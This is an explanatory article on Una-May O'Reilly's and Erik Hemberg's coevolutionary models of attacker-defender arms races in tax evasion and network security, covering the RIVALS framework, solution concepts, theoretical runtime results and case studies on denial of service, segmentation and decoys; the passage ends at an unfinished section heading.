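# Una-May O'Reilly's coevolutionary models of cyber arms races

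## The research program and how a simulated arms race works

Una-May O'Reilly is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who models conflict between the attackers and defenders of computer networks. Her models contain two computer-generated populations, one of attacks and one of defenses. Attacks and defenses compete in simulated contests, the better performers on each side survive and produce altered copies of themselves, and the cycle repeats for many generations. The simulations are meant to show people who design defenses how an attacker might respond before a real attacker does. *An Artificial Coevolutionary Framework for Adversarial AI* (O'Reilly and Hemberg, 2018) starts from the premise that defenders usually react only when an attack forces them to, which is too late.

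O'Reilly finished her doctorate at Carleton University in Ottawa in 1995 and joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory a year later, according to *Una-May O'Reilly*, a biography from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). She is now a senior research scientist at CSAIL. Her group, Anyscale Learning For All (ALFA), was called Evolutionary Design and Optimization until 2013. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and other parts of the US government provide most of its funding, according to her research statement, also titled *Una-May O'Reilly*. She calls the group's goal "Artificial Adversarial Intelligence", meaning a computational copy of the planning, learning and expert knowledge that opponents use against each other. Erik Hemberg, her co-author on the cyber models, is a research scientist in the group. MIT Technology Review's *Erik Hemberg* lists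 grammatical representations and coevolution among his specialties, and the cyber models rely on both.

### From tax shelters to networks

The group came to two-sided evolution through research on tax abuse. O'Reilly told Woods (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Adversarial Intelligence, and Cybersecurity*, that she had tried to evolve computer code in her doctoral work and was later invited, while at CSAIL, to help study the arms race between people who abuse the tax code and officials who try to stop them. Her partners included researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that works for the US government. *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014), an early result of this work, covers tax shelters that combine partnerships and trusts into networks of transactions.

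*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a real case of the pattern it models. US authorities disallowed a tax shelter called BOSS and changed their audits to detect it. A variant, "Son of BOSS", then appeared, and the new audits missed it. The paper's model, STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion And Law Through Heuristics), sets a population of tax schemes against a population of audit score sheets. A scheme is a sequence of transactions. A score sheet assigns points to suspicious kinds of event, and the points must add up to one, so watching one kind more closely leaves less attention for the others. The simulator calculates the deductible loss *d* that a scheme produces and the audit score *s*, which represents the likelihood of an audit. The scheme earns *d*(1 − *s*) and the score sheet earns −*d*(1 − *s*).

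The test case was a known tax shelter called iBOB. Mr. Jones indirectly owns most of a hotel, and selling it directly would leave him a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that he controls buys the partnership share that holds the hotel. The trust pays with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honor. A tax election then raises the hotel's recorded cost to the sale price, so the sale shows no taxable gain on paper.

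Hemberg and colleagues ran STEALTH 100 times under each of three audit regimes. When no item on the score sheet could detect iBOB, the shelter evolved in 34 percent of runs and then took over the population. When the sheet covered iBOB and every other profitable trick, the schemes never succeeded. In the third regime, the researchers forced the lowest item on every sheet to zero so that the auditors always had a blind spot, and the schemes and audits kept oscillating in response to each other. New schemes spread fast and the audits caught up slowly, which the researchers say mirrors real auditing.

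These results show that the simulation works, but they are weak evidence that it can predict new schemes. The researchers designed the third regime to produce oscillations, and iBOB was in the literature before the search began. A follow-up with a longer chain of partnerships found an extended version of iBOB in all 100 runs, but the researchers had worked out that version beforehand. They left comparison with actual tax returns for later.

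O'Reilly told Woods that the tax project made her think about where else her algorithms could reproduce adversarial behavior. She turned next to network security. *Investigating Coevolutionary Archive Based Genetic Algorithms on Cyber Defense Networks* (Garcia, Lugo and colleagues, 2017) introduced RIVALS, the framework behind most of the work since. According to MIT CSAIL's *Adversarial Cyber Security*, DARPA supported RIVALS under a program called XD3 to make networks more robust against extreme denial-of-service attacks.

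### Why treat cyber attacks as evolution

A distributed denial-of-service attack uses a botnet, a network of compromised machines, to exhaust a target's resources so that it cannot serve legitimate users. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* that such attacks resemble members of a species. The attacks vary because attackers assemble each one from interchangeable tactics. They also undergo selection, because attackers drop the variants that fail and adapt the ones that work to get around the latest countermeasure. Defenders adjust in turn, so each new generation of attacks meets a changed environment.

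Their example is Mirai, a botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices that knocked several prominent targets offline in late 2016. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months and reported in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. After its source code became public at the end of September 2016, rival operators produced dozens of variants, some of which were harder to detect or could infect new kinds of device. O'Reilly and colleagues add a chart of the botnet's size over time. The botnet grows before an attack, collapses as defenders repel the attack, and grows again as the operators adapt.

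Mirai is good evidence of variation and competition among variants, but weaker evidence that an evolutionary algorithm is the right model. The people who wrote the variants knew what they wanted to fix, whereas the algorithm's mutations are random. The 2020 paper presents the evolutionary interpretation only "at a high level of abstraction".

O'Reilly and colleagues also cite industry figures showing that the number of attacks and the spread of their sizes barely change over time. They read this as a "Red Queen" dynamic, a biologists' term for opponents who must keep adapting just to hold their place. A flat count proves little by itself, because the count would also be flat if attackers and defenders never changed anything. It also fits poorly with O'Reilly's description in MIT News' *3 Questions* in January 2025, in which the tit-for-tat improvement of two rivals goes "onwards and upwards".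 Whether a simulated arms race makes real progress or repeats itself is a practical problem for the models.

### Evolving two populations at once

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that starts with a population of random candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It keeps the better candidates and changes them by mutation, which alters one candidate at random, and crossover, which mixes parts of two. It then scores the new candidates and repeats the process for a set number of generations. The procedure doesn't require understanding why a candidate is good.

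Genetic programming applies this method to executable candidates, such as programs or plans of action. They can vary in length, and the operators that alter them keep them well formed, so a mutated program still runs. O'Reilly and colleagues consider genetic programming a natural fit for security, where the behaviors being compared must be carried out against an opponent.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores candidates by a fixed rule. In competitive coevolution, each candidate's fitness depends instead on its results against members of a second population, which is also evolving. In *From Biological to Computational Arms Races* (2020), O'Reilly and Hemberg compare attackers to predators and defenders to prey. The drawback of the method is that fitness becomes relative, so a defense that scores well in one generation may score badly in the next even if it hasn't changed.

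The number of contests also grows quickly. With 40 attacks and 40 defenses, pairing each attack with one defense takes 40 contests per generation, but a candidate's success can then depend on a lucky or unlucky draw. Testing every attack against every defense is fairer but takes 1,600 contests.

In 2020, O'Reilly and colleagues named this combination of methods Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security. They define it as research that uses genetic programming to replicate and study the behavior of cyber adversaries and the dynamics of their engagements. They present the name as a label for work already under way, but they place only three of the ten security projects in their comparison table in the field. Two of those are ALFA's own, and the third evolves intrusion-detection rules without a coevolving opponent.

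### One engagement, and then thousands

RIVALS has two connected parts. One runs the evolution and pairs attacks with defenses. The other carries out each contest between them, called an engagement, and returns the result. This second part may be a simulator, an emulated network or a physical testbed.

Before evolution starts, the researchers write two grammars, one defining every attack the model can express and the other every defense. They also specify a mission, which is a set of tasks the network has to complete, such as getting a message from one machine to another in time. At the start of each engagement, the environment resets and installs the defense. The mission then begins, and the attack runs while it is in progress. At the end, the environment measures how much of the mission succeeded and what resources each side used. The attack earns points for disrupting the mission, the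 defense earns points when its tasks are completed, and either may lose points for using resources.

The evolutionary part uses these scores to breed the next generation. The 2020 paper gives an example in which the two sides take turns. It uses a single payoff, L(*a*, *d*), for attack *a* against defense *d*, which attackers try to make small and defenders try to make large. The share of the mission that gets done would serve as such a payoff. In simplified form:

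```
A = random attacks;  D = random defenses
repeat for T generations:
    A_new = crossover(mutate(select(A)))
    a* = attack in A_new whose highest L(a, d), over all d in D, is lowest
    if a* does better than the worst attack in A: put a* in its place
    D_new = crossover(mutate(select(D)))
    d* = defense in D_new with the highest L against the strongest attack
    if d* does better than the worst defense in D: put d* in its place
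return the best attack and the best defense
```

Suppose one attack lets 10 percent of the mission succeed against the first of two defenses and 90 percent against the second, while another attack lets 50 and 60 percent succeed. The algorithm scores each attack by its result against the defense that copes with it best, so it ranks the second attack higher, with 60 percent against 90. The defenders then respond to that attack with the second defense, which saves 60 percent of the mission where the first saves 50. Scoring by the toughest opponent is one possible rule (a "solution concept"), and other versions of the framework use an average.

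O'Reilly and colleagues say this scheme lets attacks evolve more than defenses, as can happen in real systems. In the pseudocode, however, each side gets one turn per generation, and the attackers' only visible advantage is that they go first.

### How a list of numbers becomes an attack

RIVALS stores each attack as a list of integers, mutates the list, and uses a grammar to translate it into a behavior. Conor Ryan and two of his doctoral students invented this technique, called grammatical evolution, in 1998, according to Lero's *Conor Ryan*.

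An invented grammar with four rules is enough to show the translation:

```
attack = hit (0)  |  hit followed by attack (1)
hit    = disable(node, length)
node   = A (0)  |  B (1)  |  C (2)
length = short (0)  |  long (1)
```

Translating the list 7, 4, 3, 2, 5, 8 starts from the word "attack" and always expands the leftmost unfinished word. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, the next integer is divided by the number of options, and the remainder picks the option. "Attack" has two options, and 7 divided by 2 leaves 1, so the result is a hit followed by another attack. "Hit" has only one form, so it uses no integer. For the node, 4 divided by 3 leaves 1, which is B. For the length, 3 divided by 2 leaves 1, which is long. The remaining "attack" uses the 2, which leaves 0 and gives one last hit. The 5 then picks node C, and the 8 picks short. The finished attack is disable(B, long), disable(C,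 short).

Mutation changes an integer, and the effect depends heavily on which one:

| Integer list | Resulting attack |
|---|---|
| 7, 4, 3, 2, 5, 8 | disable(B, long), disable(C, short) |
| 7, **5**, 3, 2, 5, 8 | disable(C, long), disable(C, short) |
| 7, **7**, 3, 2, 5, 8 | disable(B, long), disable(C, short) |
| **6**, 4, 3, 2, 5, 8 | disable(B, long) |

Changing the 4 to a 5 moves the first hit to another node. Changing it to a 7 does nothing, because 4 and 7 leave the same remainder. Changing the opening 7 to a 6 cuts off half the attack and leaves the last three integers unread. Specialists call this low locality, meaning that a small change to the list can cause a large change in behavior, which makes the search more erratic. In *Grammatical Evolution with Coevolutionary Algorithms in Cyber Security* (2018), Hemberg, Erb Lugo and colleagues acknowledge this concern but judge that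 the method's ease of use outweighs it for now.

The real grammars in that chapter are hardly more complicated. In one, an attack is a series of one or more commands, each specifying a start time, an end time and one of seven nodes. There are 630 possible commands, half of which are pointless because they end no later than they begin. The matching defense grammar allows three defenses, each a method of routing messages.

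The group works this way for two reasons. A grammar is short enough that a network specialist who knows nothing about evolutionary algorithms can read it and check what the model assumes an attacker can do. The approach also makes the software reusable, because to study a new kind of conflict the researchers only have to write a new grammar, engagement environment and scoring rule.

The same grammar limits which attacks the model can find, since an attack that the grammar cannot express will never evolve. In the earlier tax work, the grammar was instead too broad to search well, so Hemberg and colleagues restricted STEALTH's grammar to particular assets and parties. They conceded that needing this restriction showed the 2016 model could not find good schemes without help.

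## How the models decide which attack or defense is best

Fitness in coevolution is relative to the opponents a candidate faces, so the models have no fixed scale for ranking attacks or defenses. Two defenses in the same generation may have faced different attacks, and either score can change when new attacks appear. Hemberg and colleagues therefore call the ranking "essentially an estimate".

To rank the candidates, the researchers have to decide which opponents each one meets and how to combine the results. The rule for combining them is called the solution concept.

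### Four definitions of "best"

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Three defenses each face three attacks, and the numbers give the percentage of the mission that succeeds:

| Defense | A1 | A2 | A3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| D2 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| D3 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

Hemberg and colleagues list four solution concepts. If L(*a*, *d*) is the mission completion when attack *a* meets defense *d*, they are:

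```
Maximum expected utility:  choose the d with the highest average of L(a, d) over all a
Best worst case:           choose the d with the highest minimum of L(a, d) over all a
Nash equilibrium:          choose a pair (a*, d*) such that
                           L(a*, d) <= L(a*, d*) <= L(a, d*) for every a and d
Pareto optimality:         keep d unless some other d' has L(a, d') >= L(a, d) for every a
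                           and L(a, d') > L(a, d) for at least one a
```

Under maximum expected utility, D1 is the best defense, with an average of 60. This criterion usually gives every attack in the population equal weight, so the result depends on how many copies of each attack there are. If eight of the ten attacks in a population are copies of A1, D1 averages 81 and D2 averages 53.5. If A3 spreads until it has eight copies, D1's average drops to 25 and D2 becomes the best defense, with 46.5.

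Best worst case ranks D2 first because it always saves at least 45 percent of the mission. This suits a defender who expects the attacker to study the defense and choose the attack that hurts it most. However, it ignores D1's good results against A1 and A2, and a single unlucky engagement can decide a candidate's score.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of one defense and one attack from which neither side can gain by switching alone. In the table it is D2 against A3, where 45 percent succeed. If the defender switched to D1 or D3, only 10 or 40 percent would succeed, and if the attacker switched to A1 or A2, 55 or 50 percent would. The equilibrium gives the same answer as the worst case here, as it always does when such a pair exists and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. RIVALS can also penalize each side for the resources it uses, in which case the scores aren't exact opposites and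 the two concepts can give different answers.

Pareto optimality treats each attack as a separate objective. D2 does better than D3 against all three attacks, so D3 is eliminated. D1 and D2 both stay because each does better than the other against at least one attack. The defender doesn't have to decide how much each attack matters, but is left with a set of candidates and no way to choose among them.

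No solution concept can compensate for an attack that the search has missed. If the population had never produced A3, for example, D1 would have the best average (85) and the best worst-case result (80), dominate both rivals, and form the equilibrium with A2. D1 would then be the best defense under all four concepts, even though it would do very badly against A3.

### Who meets whom

Pairing each candidate with one opponent requires few contests, but O'Reilly and colleagues warn that it has a strong bias. If D3 draws A1 and D2 draws A3, D3 scores 50 and D2 scores 45, so D3 looks better even though D2 scores higher against every attack. Testing every attack against every defense removes this kind of luck, but the number of contests grows with the square of the population size, which is a serious burden when each contest requires a network simulation or a physical testbed.

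Models can run fewer contests by not pairing every attack with every defense. Four of the ten security projects that O'Reilly and colleagues compare test each candidate against a subset of its opponents. Another design places one attack and one defense in each cell of a grid and lets them compete only with their neighbors. On a ten-by-ten grid with neighborhoods of nine cells, this would take 900 contests per generation, compared with 10,000 if every attack faced every defense.

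### The five algorithms in RIVALS

Hemberg and colleagues describe five algorithms, which differ in their solution concept and their use of archives. An archive stores earlier candidates outside the evolving populations.

| Algorithm | Selects candidates by | Keeps an archive for |
|---|---|---|
| Coev | average result | neither side |
| MinMax | worst result | neither side |
| MaxSolve | average result | both sides |
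| IPCA | Pareto optimality | one side |
| rIPCA | Pareto optimality | both sides |

Coev is the baseline, and MinMax is the same algorithm with a different scoring rule. MaxSolve adds an archive for each side, which Hemberg and colleagues capped at 20 candidates in their experiments. When an archive is full, MaxSolve keeps the defenses that resist the most attacks, or the attacks that defeat the most defenses. MaxSolve also uses the archive to guide the search, taking a parent from it with a probability of 90 percent.

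In each round, the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) breeds new attacks and defenses from the stored ones and adds the useful new attacks. It then checks the new defenses one by one and keeps those that are useful against the enlarged set of attacks. The generation counter advances only if the stored defenses have changed. IPCA guarantees monotonic progress, meaning that performance never gets worse, but this increases its running time.

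Erb Lugo's master's thesis, *Coevolutionary genetic algorithms for proactive computer network defenses* (2017), which O'Reilly and Hemberg supervised, introduced rIPCA as a faster alternative to IPCA. rIPCA discards dominated candidates on both sides, whereas IPCA discards them on only one. (Hemberg and colleagues write that IPCA discards defenses, but in their pseudocode it discards attacks.) This change gives both sides a memory but removes the guarantee of monotonic progress.

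Hemberg and colleagues explain dominance by which attacks a defense "solves". This yes-or-no test can give a different result from comparing the percentages above. If solving an attack means saving at least 45 percent of the mission, D2 solves all three attacks and D1 only two. D2 then dominates D1, so D1 is eliminated even though it saves far more than D2 against A1 and A2.

### How an arms race goes wrong

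Suppose defense X stops attack P but not Q, while defense Y stops Q but not P. Attackers using P against X switch to Q, so the defenders switch to Y. The attackers then go back to P, and the defenders go back to X. Each switch improved the score of the side that made it, but both sides are back where they started.

This cycling arises from intransitive relations, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every option loses to another. (O'Reilly and colleagues wrote "transitive domains" in their 2020 paper, but this must be a misprint, since their example is A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.) The usual remedy is an archive that keeps both P and Q as opponents, so that neither X nor Y appears to be a complete defense. The archive doesn't produce a winner, though, because X and Y each stop only one of the two attacks. The defender still needs either a new defense that stops both or a way to switch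 unpredictably between X and Y.

Forgetting can happen without such a loop. If A3 dies out of the attack population in the earlier example, D2's resistance to it no longer raises D2's fitness. D1 then displaces D2, and the defenders are exposed if a mutation brings A3 back. Keeping A3 in an archive prevents this but requires extra contests in every generation.

D1 is also an example of overspecialization, in which a candidate adapts to beat some opponents but not the rest. The remedy is to keep the opponents varied. O'Reilly and colleagues mention doing this with the grid arrangement, which restricts competition to neighbors, and by keeping some weaker candidates in the population.

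Disengagement occurs when one side becomes so strong that every contest has the same result. If every attack stops the entire mission, all defenses score zero, so selection can't favor any of them and the population drifts at random. Archived opponents from an easier stage can make candidates' scores differ again, and some algorithms deliberately search for easier opponents.

These failures are hard to spot from the scores. Hemberg and colleagues note that under the Red Queen effect, scores can rise while neither side makes consistent progress by an outside standard. Scores can also stay flat while a side improves, because its opponents are improving too.

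### Picking a winner after the runs

A finished run therefore has no clear best attack or defense. The top defense of generation 20 was scored against the attacks of generation 20, so its score isn't directly comparable with one from generation 5. Repeated runs and different algorithms add more candidates, each scored against a different set of opponents.

RIVALS ranks attacks and defenses with a component called ESTABLO. The framework saves the engagements and results of every run, and ESTABLO later filters them and puts selected attacks and defenses into a shared pool, which O'Reilly and colleagues call a compendium. It then plays every attack in the pool against every defense and ranks both attacks and defenses by several criteria, including average and worst-case results. The person designing the defense gets the rankings, along with charts that compare how the candidates behave.

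The criteria can produce different rankings. In an example with attacks on a network whose assets must be well placed, O'Reilly and colleagues found that a combined score ranked one attacker first, while the minimum score ranked another first. They also separately plot results against opponents from the attacker's own run and results against unseen opponents, which helps to expose attackers that have only adapted to familiar defenses.

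ESTABLO makes scores comparable only within the pool. If no run produced A3, the compendium doesn't contain it. Pooling several algorithms makes such a gap less likely because they search in different ways, but they all use the same grammar and simulator.

### What theorists have proved

In a separate line of research, Per Kristian Lehre, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, studies when coevolution can be relied on to find a solution. He uses runtime analysis, which derives mathematical limits on how many interactions an algorithm needs. *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (Lehre, 2022) introduced PDCoEA, an algorithm that selects attacks and defenses in pairs.

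PDCoEA draws two attack-defense pairs at random and keeps the first if it "dominates" the second. The first pair dominates if its defense does at least as well against its attack as the second pair's defense would, and its attack holds its defense to a result no better than the second pair's attack would allow. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the second pair. It then mutates both the attack and the defense in the pair it kept.

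In the invented table, (D2, A3) dominates (D1, A1). Defense D2 saves 45 percent against attack A3, while D1 saves only 10 percent. A3 is also a better attack than A1 against D2, which would save 55 percent against A1. A pair that dominates every other pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Lehre proved his results for a game called Bilinear. Each side chooses a string of *n* zeros and ones, and only the number of ones matters. If the two sides have *x* and *y* ones, the payoff is

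```
y(x - βn) - αnx
```

where α and β are constants between 0 and 1. The first side tries to make the payoff large and the second tries to make it small. The first side benefits from more ones only if *y* is above α*n*, and the second benefits from more ones only if *x* is below β*n*. The two therefore chase each other around the point where *x* = β*n* and *y* = α*n*, which is the solution. Lehre shows that dominance in this game is intransitive, so it contains the ingredient that causes cycling.

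Lehre proved that PDCoEA nevertheless gets close to the solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of interactions grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The proof covers only some versions of the game, all with α above 4/5, and requires a population of at least 2,000 times the natural logarithm of *n*, or about 12,000 for strings of 400 bits. It also requires that mutation flip no more than about 0.012 bits per string on average, so nearly all copies are exact. In his experiments, however, with suitable settings the algorithm found the exact solution for any α and β.

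A second theorem applies to any game with sufficiently few solutions. If mutation flips more than about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) bits per string on average, PDCoEA almost certainly needs exponential time. Lehre calls this limit an error threshold. Mutation above it destroys good strategies faster than selection can multiply them.

*Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) analyzes a different algorithm on Diagonal, a game with only two possible outcomes. The proof requires the number of offspring per generation to grow faster than the fourth power of the string length. In the experiments, a number proportional to the length seemed enough.

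The setup in these theorems differs greatly from RIVALS, where a grammar translates the strategies, a simulator produces the payoffs and the algorithms select differently. *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt* (Lehre, Hevia Fajardo, Hemberg, O'Reilly and others, 2023) comes somewhat closer with DefendIt, a security game in which an attacker and a defender compete for several resources, such as devices on a network. Each player fixes all its moves in advance and gets no feedback during play. The defender owns everything at the start. If only one player moves on a resource at a given time step, that player owns it; otherwise, ownership stays the same. Players earn a resource's value for each step they own it, but every move has a cost, and a player who exceeds the budget gets a penalty in place of any earnings.

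The one new theorem about DefendIt is that deciding whether a strategy can reach a given payoff against a fixed opponent is NP-complete, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The researchers therefore couldn't measure how far PDCoEA was from the best possible play, and compared algorithms with each other instead. Every 10,000 games, they collected the best attackers and defenders from each algorithm. They scored each population by the worst result of its best member against all the opponents collected so far, much as ESTABLO pools opponents from many runs.

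With ten resources, 40 time steps and a population of 500, PDCoEA overtook an algorithm that evolves a single attacker and a single defender. The simpler algorithm was ahead for the first 20,000 games, and PDCoEA was clearly ahead from 50,000 onward. Larger populations had higher payoffs at a given moment but not at the end of a run. The populations never converged on a solution. Payoffs settled into a range but kept fluctuating as the strategies changed. The researchers animated the moves in individual runs and conceded that a clear analysis of the result "defies the authors".

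They used a mutation rate of 0.3 for most experiments, which is below the error threshold but about 25 times higher than the Bilinear proof allows. When they varied the rate, the best setting depended on the budgets. Most attackers stayed within budget up to a rate of 0.44 when both sides had the smallest budget, and up to 1.0 when both had the largest. The rate of 1.0 doesn't contradict the theorem's limit of 0.69, because the theorem is about finding a rare solution, and many strategies are within budget when the budget is large.

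Setting the mutation rate by hand is therefore awkward, especially if opponents or budgets change. *A Self-adaptive Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Hevia Fajardo, Hemberg and colleagues, 2024) lets each competitor's rate evolve along with its strategy. In experiments that included a simple bilinear game and changing environments, the rates converged near the error threshold. The payoffs were rarely poor. They often matched those from a fixed rate at the same level, and on a few runs they were higher.

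## Four case studies: denial of service, segmentation, deception and patching

ALFA has applied coevolution to four problems in network defense, each with its own network, choices and scoring rule. Three of the studies, named DIFFRACTED, AVAIL and DARK-HORSE, run on RIVALS. The fourth, EvoAPT, is a later system that takes its attacks from public databases.

### Denial of service on peer-to-peer networks

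DIFFRACTED simulates denial-of-service attacks on peer-to-peer networks, which have no central server to knock out. Hemberg and colleagues used three networks, with 7, 25 and 36 nodes. An attack picks one or more nodes and disables each of them completely for a set time. The defense has to get a message from one node to another before a deadline, and it can choose among three ways of routing it:

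- Shortest path sends the message along the shortest route and waits if an attack blocks a node on the way.
- Flooding sends copies along every available route.
- Chord arranges the nodes in a logical ring. Each node keeps a short table of other nodes and passes the message to one closer to the destination.

Mission success is 1 if the message arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* as the number of nodes attacked, the scores are:

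```
defense = success / (time × hops)
attack  = (1 - success) / (n × total duration + n)
```

An attack that stops the message scores 1/3 if it disables one node for two time units, but only 1/10 if it has to disable two nodes for two units each.

On the smallest network, the researchers also checked the routing methods exhaustively against attacks that lasted the whole task. Shortest path failed whenever an attack hit any node on its route. Flooding failed if the attack hit the start or end node or cut every route between them. Chord failed only if the attack disabled every node. The algorithms likewise converged on Chord when the simulator modeled only the logical ring. In one run, the attackers' average score rose briefly, dropped to zero as Chord spread, and then oscillated because mutation kept bringing back weaker defenses that they could beat.

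Part of Chord's advantage comes from the simulator, which repairs the ring as soon as a node drops out, whereas real Chord networks repair themselves through periodic checks.

The recommended defense changed when the researchers added the physical network underneath the ring, even though the attacks and the three routing methods were the same kind as before. Each step around the ring now passed through several physical nodes, which raised Chord's hop count and lowered its score. Shortest path never won. The winner varied between Chord and flooding on the two smaller networks, and all five algorithms selected flooding on the largest.

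Routing has only three possible defenses, so it is a weak test of the defenders' search. In a second, harder problem, asset placement, the defender decides where to put the people or software needed for six tasks, each of which connects two assets. There are about 14 billion possible placements on the 7-node network. A defense's score is the share of tasks that stay connected, with penalties for trivial or duplicate tasks. An attack's score is the share of tasks that fail, minus a very small penalty for each node it disables.

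Erb Lugo also ran the five algorithms on Compare-on-one, a standard benchmark for coevolution. The table gives average final defense scores over 30 runs, after 1,000 generations on the benchmark and 20 on the network problems:

| Algorithm | Benchmark | Benchmark time | Placement, 7 nodes | Placement, 25 nodes | Placement, 36 nodes | Routing, 7 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coev | 0.523 | 15 s | 0.132 | 0.380 | 0.182 | 0.091 |
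| MinMax | 0.000 | 12 s | 0.017 | 0.267 | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| MaxSolve | 0.497 | 23 s | 0.282 | 0.267 | 0.184 | 0.088 |
| IPCA | 0.848 | 936 s | 0.461 | 0.805 | 0.338 | 0.097 |
| rIPCA | 0.780 | 62 s | 0.333 | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.128 |

(MinMax and MaxSolve have identical entries for placement on 25 nodes, down to the standard deviation, which may be a copying error.)

IPCA had the highest score on the benchmark and on all three placement problems, with rIPCA second. On the benchmark, rIPCA scored 8 percent lower than IPCA but ran 15 times faster. IPCA slows down because one of its populations grows without limit and every new member adds contests. rIPCA's speed advantage depends on the problem. For routing on the 25-node network, IPCA and rIPCA both took about 267 seconds, and all five algorithms had final scores between 0.005 and 0.008.

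The comparison isn't quite fair to MinMax. Each score is the fitness of the best defense in the last generation, so each algorithm is judged against its own attackers and by its own rule. The same defense would score worse under MinMax's worst-case rule than under Coev's average. Testing the defenses against a common pool of opponents would have fixed this, but Hemberg and colleagues left that for future work.

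There is also some doubt about which simulator produced the routing scores. Erb Lugo attributes them to a version that distinguishes the physical and logical layers, but Hemberg and colleagues report the same scores for the logical ring alone and give separate scores for the combined simulation.

The main simplification is in the attacks, which Lugo, Garcia and colleagues (2017) call "modestly modeled" in *Developing Proactive Defenses for Computer Networks with Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms*. A node is either working or gone, so the simulation leaves out congestion and partial slowdowns. It also leaves out low-intensity attacks that hide in normal traffic, which Hemberg and colleagues hoped to study later.

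### Malware in a segmented network

In AVAIL, the attacker compromises a device inside an organization's network instead of disabling nodes from outside. Malware spreads from that device to connected ones and delays the mission whenever it reaches a device the mission depends on.

Network segmentation limits this spread by dividing the network into enclaves. Small enclaves contain an infection better and take less time to clean, but communication between enclaves adds overhead that slows the mission even when nobody is attacking. In *Adversarial co-evolution of attack and defense in a segmented computer network environment*, Hemberg, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off on four network topologies. They worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center.

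The defender places the mission's devices in the enclaves and sets the sensitivity of the monitoring taps in each. The attacker chooses the number, strength and duration of the attacks. A Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws to represent chance events, then models how the malware spreads and how the defender detects it. Slides for a talk on O'Reilly and Hemberg's framework list mission delay and remaining budget as components of both sides' scores. According to the slides, realistic parameters came from a validated low-level emulator.

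The group's accounts differ on how AVAIL combines the results of many contests. O'Reilly and colleagues say it uses maximum expected utility, or the average result, whereas the slides give the objective as "minmax", which normally means the worst case. Lincoln Laboratory's summary of the original study mentions neither. The two descriptions may be compatible, because ALFA also uses "minimax" loosely for two sides with opposite goals. EvoAPT's "minimax" objective, for example, adds up a candidate's results instead of taking the worst one.

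Hemberg, Zipkin and colleagues report that they generated strong attack patterns "not identified a priori" and found defensive configurations that minimize mission delay against them. The summary gives no figures for either result, so it is unclear how much delay the evolved defenses prevented. According to the summary, they generated the attack patterns first and then added the coevolutionary algorithm to find good configurations, so the new attacks may have come from the simulation model before coevolution started.

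AVAIL models malware only as a rate of spread. It also fixes the segmentation in advance, so the defender can arrange devices within a given set of enclaves but can't evolve a new set. Comparing the four topologies is therefore the only way to determine how much to segment a network.

### Decoys against reconnaissance

An intruder who has taken over one machine usually needs to find out what else is on the network. DARK-HORSE focuses on this stage. In *Adversarially Adapting Deceptive Views and Reconnaissance Scans on a Software Defined Network*, Kelly, DeLaus and colleagues (2019) used a software-defined network, in which a central program controls how traffic moves. The program can show each machine a false picture of the network that includes extra subnets and decoy machines called honeypots. Stefan Achleitner and colleagues had already built this deception system, and ALFA added the evolving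 opponents.

The defense chooses the number of subnets, honeypots and real machines. It also decides whether to spread the real machines evenly, scatter them at random or crowd them into one subnet. The attack chooses how many addresses to scan, how many to scan at a time and in what order. Each contest runs a real scanning tool on an emulated network. The defense's score is:

```
25(1 - d/t) + min(25, n) + max(0, 50 - 25h/H)
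```

Here *d* is the time until the first detection, *t* is the length of the scan, *n* is the number of detections, and *h* is how many of the *H* real machines the scan found. The attack gets the inverse of this score. Since *h* can't exceed *H*, the last term never falls below 25. A defense can therefore score up to 75 out of 100 even if the scan finds every real machine.

Kelly and colleagues began with two experiments in which only one side evolved. In the first, they evolved defenses against 20 fixed scans, and in the second, they evolved scans against 24 fixed defenses. Small scans and scans that started nearby were the hardest to defend against. Crowding was the most common choice among the evolved defenses, used by 11 of 20, but the fixed defenses that used it did worst against evolving scans.

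The researchers say that an evolving defense can move the crowded subnet away from a fixed scan, while an evolving scan can adapt to find it. Their measurements don't support the first claim. In 5 of the 11 winning defenses with crowding, the scan found every real machine. On average, it found about 77 percent of the real machines in the crowded defenses and 30 percent in the other nine. Crowding may have won partly because the scoring rule penalizes exposure so lightly.

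When both sides evolved, Kelly and colleagues used a lockstep algorithm that gave one side three generations for each generation of the other. They report that the defenders' average score was 83 against fixed scans but barely above 60 against evolving ones, and conclude that an adaptive attacker could threaten even an adaptive defense. It is plausible that defenders scored lower against evolving scans, but the figure of 83 doesn't match the published formula. Even if the defenders had detected every scan instantly, the measurements for the 20 evolved defenses would give an average of only about 74.

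Kelly and colleagues also found that the best configurations depended on which side evolved faster, but they report the details inconsistently. They pair faster-evolving attacks with small scan batches and randomly scattered machines in the introduction, but with large batches and evenly spread machines in the results table. They ran every experiment twice and reported the better run, so chance could account for much of the difference.

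The main simplification is that the score has no penalty for deception. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that extra subnets and honeypots would slow normal traffic in a real network. The evolved defenses averaged 5.5 subnets out of a maximum of 6. The finding that more deception is better therefore results largely from the scoring rule.

### Patching against known attack patterns

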